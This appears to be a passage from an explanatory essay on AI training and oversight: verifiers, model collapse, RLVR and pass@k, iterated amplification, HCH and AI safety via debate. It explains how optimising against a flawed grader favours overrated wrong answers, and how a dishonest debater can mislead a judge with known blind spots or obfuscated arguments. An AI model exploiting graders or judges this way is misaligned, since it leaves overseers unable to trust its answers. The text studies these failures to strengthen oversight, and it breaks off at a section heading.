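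People's preferences are also contingent, so search alone cannot reveal them. The model that had to pick the better of two poems could not discover that the experimenters preferred the one that mentioned the sun. A planner with unlimited computing power could find the bus network that best balances speed against cost, but only after learning how much the residents care about each. A developer can train a model to predict such preferences and use its scores in place of rules, but a search may then find answers that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

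## Selecting among a model's own outputs

Many tasks have a verifier that is right more often than not, though few have one as reliable as the rules of Go. A developer can sample many answers from a model, keep those the verifier accepts, and train the model on them. Because the model wrote the answers itself, any new information has to come from the verifier.

### How a check changes the odds

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them right, and a verifier passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The verifier then passes 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of the answers that pass are right, compared with 10% of the original answers.

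Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general rule:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass).

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the check makes the odds even, which is an accuracy of 50%. A second verifier with the same error rates but independent errors multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the accuracy to 90%, and a third such verifier raises it to 98.8%. But if the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdict, the accuracy stays at 50%.

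Checks also discard some right answers. The model has to write about 5.6 answers for each one that passes a single check, and about 14 for each one that passes three independent checks.

Verifiers that share errors cannot reach such high accuracy. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain a mistake that every verifier misses, the verifiers' other errors are independent, and each verifier still passes 10% of wrong answers overall.

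| Checks | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 16 | 83% |
| 3 | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| 5 | 59 | 9 | 87% |
| 10 | 35 | 9 | 79% |

After three checks, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are ones no verifier can catch. Further checks mostly remove correct answers, so accuracy falls.

Whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic also determines what happens when training and checking alternate. Suppose the model trains on the answers that passed one check and learns to reproduce them, so that half of its new answers are right. If the verifier's errors are random, using it again raises the accuracy to 90%. If it always misses the same mistakes, the wrong answers the model has learned are ones that pass, so another round leaves the accuracy at 50%.

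### How much one grade can teach

Like any yes-or-no label, a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if half of all attempts pass. If 1% pass, the average is

0.01 × log₂(100) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

When about 1% of attempts pass, a pass provides 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.014 bits, so a thousand attempts supply at most 81 bits.

Verifier errors further reduce how much a grade tells us about whether an answer is right. In the example where 10% of answers are right, 18% pass, so a grade has an entropy of 0.68 bits. Only 0.21 of those bits concern whether the answer is right, and the rest is noise from the verifier. A worked solution can supply much more information than a grade, because naming one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten bits and a long solution involves many such choices.

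### Training on everything the model writes

Without a check, even this small supply of information is missing. If a new model *q* trains on unselected outputs of an old model *p*, its average loss is

H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero only when *q* equals *p*, which is why perfect training in a closed loop just reproduces the old model. Selection changes the target. The share of each answer in the training data is then proportional to *p*(answer) × probability that the answer passes, which favours right answers if the check does.

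In practice, a model trained on a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs drifts away from that predecessor. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that nothing makes this drift an improvement. Suppose a model gives some unusual answer 1% of the time. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of omitting it. If the next model learns only from such a sample and never gives the answer, its successors cannot recover it.

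Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. The best-known experiments, by Shumailov and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that they covered three kinds of generative model, including a language model. Errors in the models' distributions accumulated at first, and later the rare events disappeared permanently. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must keep adding fresh human data.

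The result depends on what happens to the old data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies models that train only on their immediate predecessor's outputs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead proposes accumulating real and synthetic data together. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a developer keeps 100 real examples and adds 100 model outputs each round, and the model estimates how common some answer is from the whole collection. In round *t*, the new batch makes up only 1/*t* of the data, so its sampling error adds at most 1/*t*² times the variance of the original sample. The total variance is therefore at most

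1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64

times the original, and the standard error never grows by more than 28%. If each batch replaces the last, the errors keep accumulating until the model either always gives the answer or never does.

Developers can also add fresh real data in shrinking proportions. Zenil argued that a system must degenerate as the share of outside data approaches zero, but Zenil and colleagues now call that claim too strong. In their simple model, a share α of outside data removes a share α of the remaining error. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, but with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% is never removed.

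Preserving old data can stop a model from getting worse, but improving it requires a check that has some connection with the truth. For computer code, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* finds that compiling or running a program provides such a check, whereas an AI model's review of its own code does not. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports training a model with half a billion parameters on scores from various other models. With the largest as verifier, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 70% of comparisons. A verifier with random weights did worse than every pretrained one but still produced a 56% win rate, so some of the gain did not depend on the verifier's pretraining.

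### When the model checks its own answers

A model that checks its own answers adds no outside information, but it may still improve, because checking is often easier than answering. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them the generation–verification gap.

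Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for any process that moves a model towards answers that the model itself scores highly. In the simplest version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time it starts with word B, followed by one particular continuation in 90% of cases. Choosing the most probable word at each step gives an answer that begins with A and has a probability of 6%, whereas the most probable complete answer begins with B and has a probability of 36%.

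If the model writes 20 answers and keeps the most probable one, it will almost certainly find the 36% answer. If training on the answers it keeps then raises one of them above 50% probability, choosing the most probable word at each step is guaranteed to find that answer.

The number of attempts needed to find a model's best answer depends on how often the model produces it, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. An answer with a probability of 1% takes about 100 attempts to find on average, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that only sample answers and read off their probabilities cannot avoid needing a number of attempts that grows in this way. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid this growth for some families of models.

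In experiments with small language models, choosing the most probable of up to 50 answers always beat taking one at random. It often beat picking the most probable word at each step, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Training one model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on the selected answers raised its accuracy by 19% on a set of mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on primary-school arithmetic, relative to its accuracy when picking word by word. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may slightly overstate what the model could achieve without outside feedback.

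Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where such gains end. Their "solver" is the model giving one answer, and their "verifier" is the same model choosing the best of several. They measure each by its uncertainty, the average negative log probability of its answers, and assume that

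rate at which the solver's uncertainty falls = α × gap,

rate at which the verifier's uncertainty falls = β × gap.

The gap is the difference between the two uncertainties, less any part that training cannot close. Because α is larger than β, the solver's uncertainty falls faster, and the gap shrinks exponentially. Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 10 and falls three times as fast as the other, which starts at 6. If the gap closes completely, both end at 4. A larger initial gap would allow more improvement, and without a gap there would be none.

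Sun and colleagues ran ten rounds of self-improvement on several models and measured their accuracy on the training problems. In a variant, they replaced some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model.

| Model and problems | Before | After self-improvement | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, harder mathematics | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, school arithmetic | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
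| Llama-3.2-3B, harder mathematics | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school arithmetic | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The uncertainties levelled off roughly as the equations predict, but many processes level off this way, so a good fit doesn't prove that the gap causes the improvement. A model can also have low uncertainty and still be wrong. The outside answers helped mainly on the harder problems, where DeepSeek-V3's accuracy of 60% was well above the students'. They helped little on arithmetic, where it scored 91%.

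### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) builds selection into training. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The program compares final answers with known ones in mathematics and runs tests in programming. The known answers and tests are outside information, but researchers disagree about whether training on the grades enables the model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably.

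A common method, GRPO, gives each answer a weight:

weight = (grade − average grade in the group) / standard deviation of the grades.

If two out of eight answers are right, each right answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method therefore improves the model least on the problems where it has the most to learn.

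Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR extends what a model can do by giving it many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

To estimate pass@*k*, an experimenter collects *n* attempts, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

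Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. In one run, they tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems held back from training.

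| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the same original model solved 23 at least once, while a version of it from a different training run solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read one original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school arithmetic. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success.

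They also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. The solutions resembled those the original was most likely to write, but this test covered only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original at every *k*. This fits the information account, since a worked solution can show a student steps it would almost never try, while a grade applies only to steps it has already tried.

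Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR differs from AlphaGo Zero's training because it relies on pretraining. A language model can produce so many possible texts that it needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, but they think pretraining also keeps most of its attempts close to what it already does.

### What later tests found

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k as the measure. It uses a stricter version that counts an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct, and concludes from the results that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning.

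Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the published crossovers could be due to chance. Yang required statistical evidence that a trained model was ahead at some small *k* and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and none did after Yang corrected for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had studied four of the nine. Some of the tests were unlikely to detect a small loss, so they don't show that the crossovers were absent.

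Length limits can also create or hide a crossover. Models write longer solutions before RLVR, and a solution that exceeds the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model exceeded it on 31% of attempts and its trained version on 12%. Yang therefore repeated the comparison with a limit of 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

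The losses came from a small group of problems. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. One trained version solved the first 105 times and the second not at all. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the original could solve, the trained models settled on a single wrong answer, often the original's most common mistake. They usually still gave that answer when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. On other problems of similar difficulty, they improved several-fold.

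In a controlled test on 3,000 new problems, four RLVR versions of another small model fell behind the original at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Liu treats a model as a mixture of fixed strategies. Training multiplies the weight of each strategy by e^(τ*f*), where *f* is its average success and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the model uses the two equally often. The model's pass@1 is 50%. If training shifts the weights to 90% and 10%, pass@1 rises to 58%, but pass@16 falls from almost 100% to 93%.

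The theorem applies when each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting weight to it doesn't reduce performance on any of them. The set-up also rules out new strategies, because a strategy that starts with zero weight stays at zero. The theorem can therefore explain why known strategies compete, but it can't show whether a real model can build a new one.

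Other experiments suggest that models can learn new combinations of familiar steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models then solved problems with more numbers and used forms of expression absent from training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for a model trained on single problems. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems requiring a new kind of strategy, even when RLVR had greatly improved the separate skills.

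A few solutions from a teacher can help a model learn from the hardest problems, because they supply information that grades on failed attempts cannot. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of the hard ones before starting RLVR. They did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points from the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

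The disagreement continued into November 2026, when *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that RLVR had raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do. The result is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because on a test of 30 problems, such as AIME, the drop in pass@64 would be a single problem.

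As of late 2026, the evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes, and sometimes leaves it unable to solve a few of them. Solutions from outside the model can extend the range of problems it can solve.

Whether an ability was "already there" also depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. If training raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would succeed 35% of the time. The model could produce the solution before training, but a test with 4,096 attempts would be unlikely to find it. The experiments also cover only models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

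### Optimising against a flawed grader

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works best with a test that wrong answers rarely pass. When no such test exists and developers use a trained grader instead, selecting more strongly for high scores produces better answers at first, but it also favors more answers that the grader mistakenly rates highly.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and one in 1,000 is a wrong answer that a grader scores above every right one. The grader scores all other wrong answers below the right ones. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

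| Answers to choose from | Chance of keeping a right answer | Chance of keeping an overrated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The grader makes the same mistakes in every row. It looks excellent with ten answers because the overrated kind seldom appears among them.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell when a model chose among more of its own answers. With GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, choosing the answer with the highest probability favoured short answers, because every extra word lowers the whole answer's probability. These short answers left out steps the model needed to get the right result. In other cases, the model was so poor at the task that its scores did not reliably show which answers were correct.

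Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score/β).

In the example, suppose ordinary wrong answers score 0, right ones 1 and overrated ones 2. With β = 1, 54% of the new model's answers are right and 0.5% are overrated. With β = 0.2, the figures are 66% and 33%. With β = 0.1, they are 1% and 99%. The average score rises each time β is lowered, so a developer who watches only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

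Stopping early or keeping a strong penalty limits the damage, but choosing when to stop or how strong to make the penalty requires some true labels. A developer can also retrain the grader on the answers it overrated, but someone must first recognise that those answers are wrong. This is difficult when the supervisor can't judge them, although a second model might help by pointing out the flaws, as in debate.

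## Amplifying a supervisor by dividing questions into parts

A person who cannot judge a long answer may still be able to judge its parts. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on this. In each round, the person divides a hard question into parts, the current model answers them, and the next model learns to give the combined answer directly.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how people measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The model answers that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person combines these facts, which the model had but had not put together, and concludes that sugar is about six times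 as soluble.

### The algorithm

Training a model this way takes far more worked answers than a person could supply, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person, and run four processes at once.

1. The person answers a sample of questions with the main model's help. They pose a fixed number of sub-questions, one at a time, and see each reply before choosing the next.
2. The imitator learns to predict the person's sub-questions and final answers.
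3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model trains on the questions and answers from step 3, without the sub-questions.

The imitator's task is easier than the main model's, because it only has to learn how to divide questions and combine replies. It has to keep learning, since the replies change as the main model improves.

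The person doesn't have to read all the material a question is about. If the question is about the risks in a hundred-page design document, the main model reads the whole document and the person looks up short passages as needed.

### Following a permutation for 64 steps

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five problems with known answers. In one, the model receives a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. The model must find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule.

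In the permutation 1→3→5→2→4→1, to find where item 1 is after four steps, the expert first asks where it is after two. The reply is 5. The expert then asks where 5 goes in two steps, and the reply, 4, is the answer. In the same way, 64 steps split into two runs of 32, each of those into two runs of 16, and so on down to single steps. If the number of steps is odd, the expert takes the leftover step at the end.

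At first the model answers at random, but the expert can follow two or three steps without its help. Once the model has learned those answers, the expert can use them to follow four to seven steps, and after the model learns those too, eight to 15. Each new stage doubles the range, although the expert only joins two runs and sometimes adds a step.

The "expert" in these experiments was a program written for each task. It could look up basic facts, such as where a single step leads, and always received the right answer.

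| Task | How the expert divides the question | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a permutation | Two runs of half the length | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the two variables in its definition, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all binary strings that match a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
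| Find which label belongs to a point's part of a network | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route between two points | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

In the shortest-route task, the expert uses a small search to find the first point on a route. It takes the model's current suggestion and a second candidate, which is either another suggestion or a random neighbour. It checks that both are one step from the start, asks the model how far each is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. The model's suggestions can therefore improve even if the first ones are poor.

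Christiano and colleagues wanted amplification to match ordinary training on true labels while requiring much less from the expert. It solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification needed only the thousands of calls shown in the table, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because the system produced its own training answers.

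The trained model could answer questions that the expert could not have answered without help, so its outputs were more useful than the expert's signal. The added usefulness came from the facts in the material and from computation, as the verdicts in the counters game did. It did not come from memory, because each set of questions used a new random permutation or network.

The experiments are weak evidence about harder tasks. The programs divided every question perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real problems. They expect a realistic imitator to need much more data, perhaps enough to train a good language model.

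### How errors build up

The lookups in these experiments were always right, but a person's small judgments would not be. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 steps are right about 53% of the time (0.99^64). For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 6,400 tries.

Dividing the chain into halves does not avoid the problem. If the model's error rate on 32-step questions is *e*, the expert needs two right answers, so the error rate on 64 steps is 2*e* − *e*². The next model trains on these answers. Let *r* be the share of the errors that survive training, so that

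new error rate = *r*(2*e* − *e*²).

Starting from an error rate of 1% on single steps, six doublings have the following effect.

| Share of errors that survive each round | Error rate on 64 steps |
|---|---|
| All | 47% |
| Three-quarters | 10% |
| Half | 1% |

Training can average out random errors, but systematic ones tend to survive and spread to every question that depends on them.

In the permutation task, the model was less accurate at every depth than the combination of expert and helpers it was learning from. That combination was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level simpler. The scheme still worked because the single steps were exact and continued training made the other errors small.

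The expert can also check replies. In the shortest-route task, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer when a suggested point was not adjacent. The expert could also ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which would raise the chance of getting all 64 steps right from 53% to 98% if the errors were independent. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the gain could be much smaller.

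### AlphaGo Zero without a winner

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for this approach. Both systems train a fast model to copy a slow process (search in AlphaGo Zero, a person with helpers in amplification), and both move towards a fixed point where the slow process no longer improves on the model.

Christiano was interested in safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, which nobody knows how to write, whereas amplification needs only a way to improve a model without changing its aims. Christiano thought that a search for ways to achieve some simple goal in the real world would not preserve those aims, but that letting a well-meaning model think for longer might.

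Amplification also has less ground truth to learn from than AlphaGo Zero. A game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always has a true result to learn from. Amplification has only the questions that a person can answer unaided, plus any facts they can look up. A reply in the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* accepts that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason and more likely to be stable, and says that this doubt was part of the motivation for the experiments.

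### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

The fixed point of amplification has a name, HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imaginary system in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit:

HCH(question) = the person's answer when HCH answers their sub-questions.

If each person consults ten copies and the tree stops after five levels of helpers, it contains 111,111 people. If each works for one day, the answer represents about 300 years of work.

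*Capability amplification* builds a very similar limit, starting from a model that does nothing. Amplifying that model once gives a person working alone. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone, and so on. Under some simple conditions the sequence converges. No computer could run the result, but it helps show what amplification can achieve. If no arrangement of copies of a person could carry out a task, no amplification procedure based on that person could reach a model that does.

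The limit from information theory also applies to HCH, because its answers depend only on the person, the question and whatever facts the copies can look up. No tree, however large, could identify the infected blood sample without a test. In the salt and sugar example, dividing the question would have been useless if the model had not known the two quantities. A pretrained model could supply many such facts. The models in the 2018 experiments started with random weights, so they had to get their facts from the material.

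A trained model will match HCH only if the distilling step is faithful. The training questions must cover the sub-questions people will ask as well as the questions that matter in themselves. Christiano and colleagues leave this to the system's designer. A more serious concern is that a model may match the slow process on its training questions but behave differently on others. For example, it could learn to predict what the person would believe, as the human simulator does. A commenter on Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero calls making distillation safe the hardest challenge for the approach.

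### Insight that may not divide

The most important assumption is that people can divide hard questions into parts they can answer. Christiano gives an example in *Capability amplification* where this looks doubtful. Suppose copies of a person who has never learned calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for one day. One day may be too short for any copy to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, which together would have to explain the theory correctly even though none of them understands it. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

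One reply is that the trained model does not have to divide problems into parts. It never sees the sub-questions, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. This is a good answer to the complaint that dividing problems is inefficient, but it helps less with the textbook, because the model's training answers still come from people who divided the problem into parts. If they cannot produce a good explanation, the model has none to learn from, unless pretraining has already given it the missing understanding.

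Christiano and colleagues also argue that teamwork only has to help a little. For example, ten copies that together do 10% better than one would provide enough of a training signal. The copies have advantages over a human team too, since they can work one after another and have no conflicting interests. For a new transit system, they could separately estimate construction costs, likely delays and which groups of passengers would benefit, and a person could decide how much each matters.

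Small gains add up to a large one only if they don't shrink too quickly. If each round improved performance by 10%, performance would double in about eight rounds. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. *Capability amplification* calls such a limit an obstruction, meaning a dividing line between weaker and stronger models that amplification cannot cross. It recommends searching for obstructions and for ways around them at the same time, and describes amplification as less tractable than the other research problems Christiano had proposed.

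Another reply is to give each person more time. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that a human thinking for a long time could probably reach what now counts as superhuman performance. The difficulty is getting the same result from short pieces of work. Each copy could learn calculus if given a year, but the person or imitator would then have to provide year-long examples.

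Mathematical proof is the best case for dividing questions into parts, since a proof turns a hard problem into a long sequence of simple steps. People can check these steps one at a time, but finding them may still require a person or model to understand the problem as a whole. This suggests letting the model find the answer and using division only to check it.

### Two debaters and one judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a method in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question, whereas in debate, a debater answers them while trying to defend its position. The person's verdict provides at most one bit per debate, so the debaters supply nearly all the content of the argument.

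The permutation shows why competition can help. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that 64 steps from some item lead to item 20, and the other, the challenger, denies it. The proposer must name the item reached after 32 steps, and the challenger then disputes one of the two halves. The proposer names the midpoint of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way. After six rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge looks up.

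If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the proposer gives, so a skilled challenger can always pick a false half to dispute. If the original claim is true, the proposer can win by giving the true midpoints. The judge therefore settles a question about 64 steps with one lookup.

The same game works for any computation with limited memory. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. A memory of *m* bits has only 2^*m* possible states, and a computation that returns to an earlier state will never finish. So a computation that finishes takes fewer than 2^*m* steps, and about *m* rounds of halving are enough to reach a single step. With 50 bits of memory, the computation could take about 10^15 steps, but the debate would take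 only about 50 rounds.

The central theoretical result about debate is that, under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. With a single adviser who supplies an argument to check, the same judge could decide only questions in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

The debaters cannot write human judgment down as a formula, but the halving game still works if some steps consist of asking the judge a small question. Complexity theorists say that such results "relativise", and Irving argued in June 2025 that debate needs this property.

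Debate is still vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. A judge who is right on 99% of single steps now makes one judgment rather than 64, but this raises the reliability of the answer from 53% to 99% only if the debaters do not know where the judge goes wrong. If the judge always misreads the same 1% of steps, a chain of 64 contains at least one of them about 47% of the time. A proposer who knows which steps the judge misreads can defend the wrong answer that follows from the misreading, and the judge will reject the challenger's correction.

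Irving, Christiano and Amodei also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time without a debate. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support different digits, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

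### Flaws that neither debater can find

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. In the debate about 10^15 steps, the challenger has to know which half is false and may be unable to work this out. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call the resulting problem obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Suppose a debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 500-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The other debater can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but the judge understands only division. Exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false, and the other debater would have to factor the number to find it.

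If the honest debater could tell which half of the ranges held the factor, ten rounds would expose the false claim. Otherwise it has to guess, and it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right range. The judge also can't side with a debater who says only that there is a mistake somewhere, because anyone can say this about a long argument that is correct.

In June 2025 Irving posted a response to the problem, a new form of debate developed with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In prover–estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The estimator does not have to identify a false claim. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

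In the example, the estimator can give each range a probability of 1,023/1,024 of containing no factor. The small chances of error add up to one expected mistake, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. To win, the prover must identify a probability that is wrong, but it can't locate the factor any better than the estimator can. If it picks a range at random and bets that the probability is too low, it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 of 1,024 cases and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other, so on average it gains nothing.

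Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion. This condition excludes some good arguments as well as bad ones. If an honest argument needs 1,024 independent steps and each has a 1/1,024 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. An argument with several lines of evidence, most of which could fail without affecting the result, is much more stable. The theorem does not show how many important truths have arguments of this kind.

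### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments with language models test a simpler form of debate, usually a few rounds of argument with no formal division into claims. Their results depend heavily on whether the debaters have facts that the judge lacks.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Weaker models judging the debates were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the story or a debate. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had found that short written arguments for two competing answers did not help people with a similar task, so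 the design of the debate seems to matter.

These gains show that debate can pass on facts, but a judge may still be unable to follow difficult reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found that debate again helped when the judge could not see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics, programming and logic problems, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. So adding an opponent reduces the risk that a persuasive but unreliable adviser will mislead the judge, even when the judge would do as well with no adviser.

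Debate can also improve the labels in weak-to-strong training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li have copies of a strong model debate each question. They train the weak supervisor on true labels, with the debates included in its input. The supervisor then uses new debates to label new items, and the strong student trains on those labels. On the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, these students performed better than students from plain weak-to-strong training. An ensemble of weak supervisors made better use of the long arguments than a single supervisor did.

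The supervisor gets the additional information in these labels from the strong model's arguments, so the student learns partly from information already in its own pretraining. Debate is still useful because it helps the supervisor decide which of the strong model's claims to believe.

### What Yudkowsky and Irving disagree about

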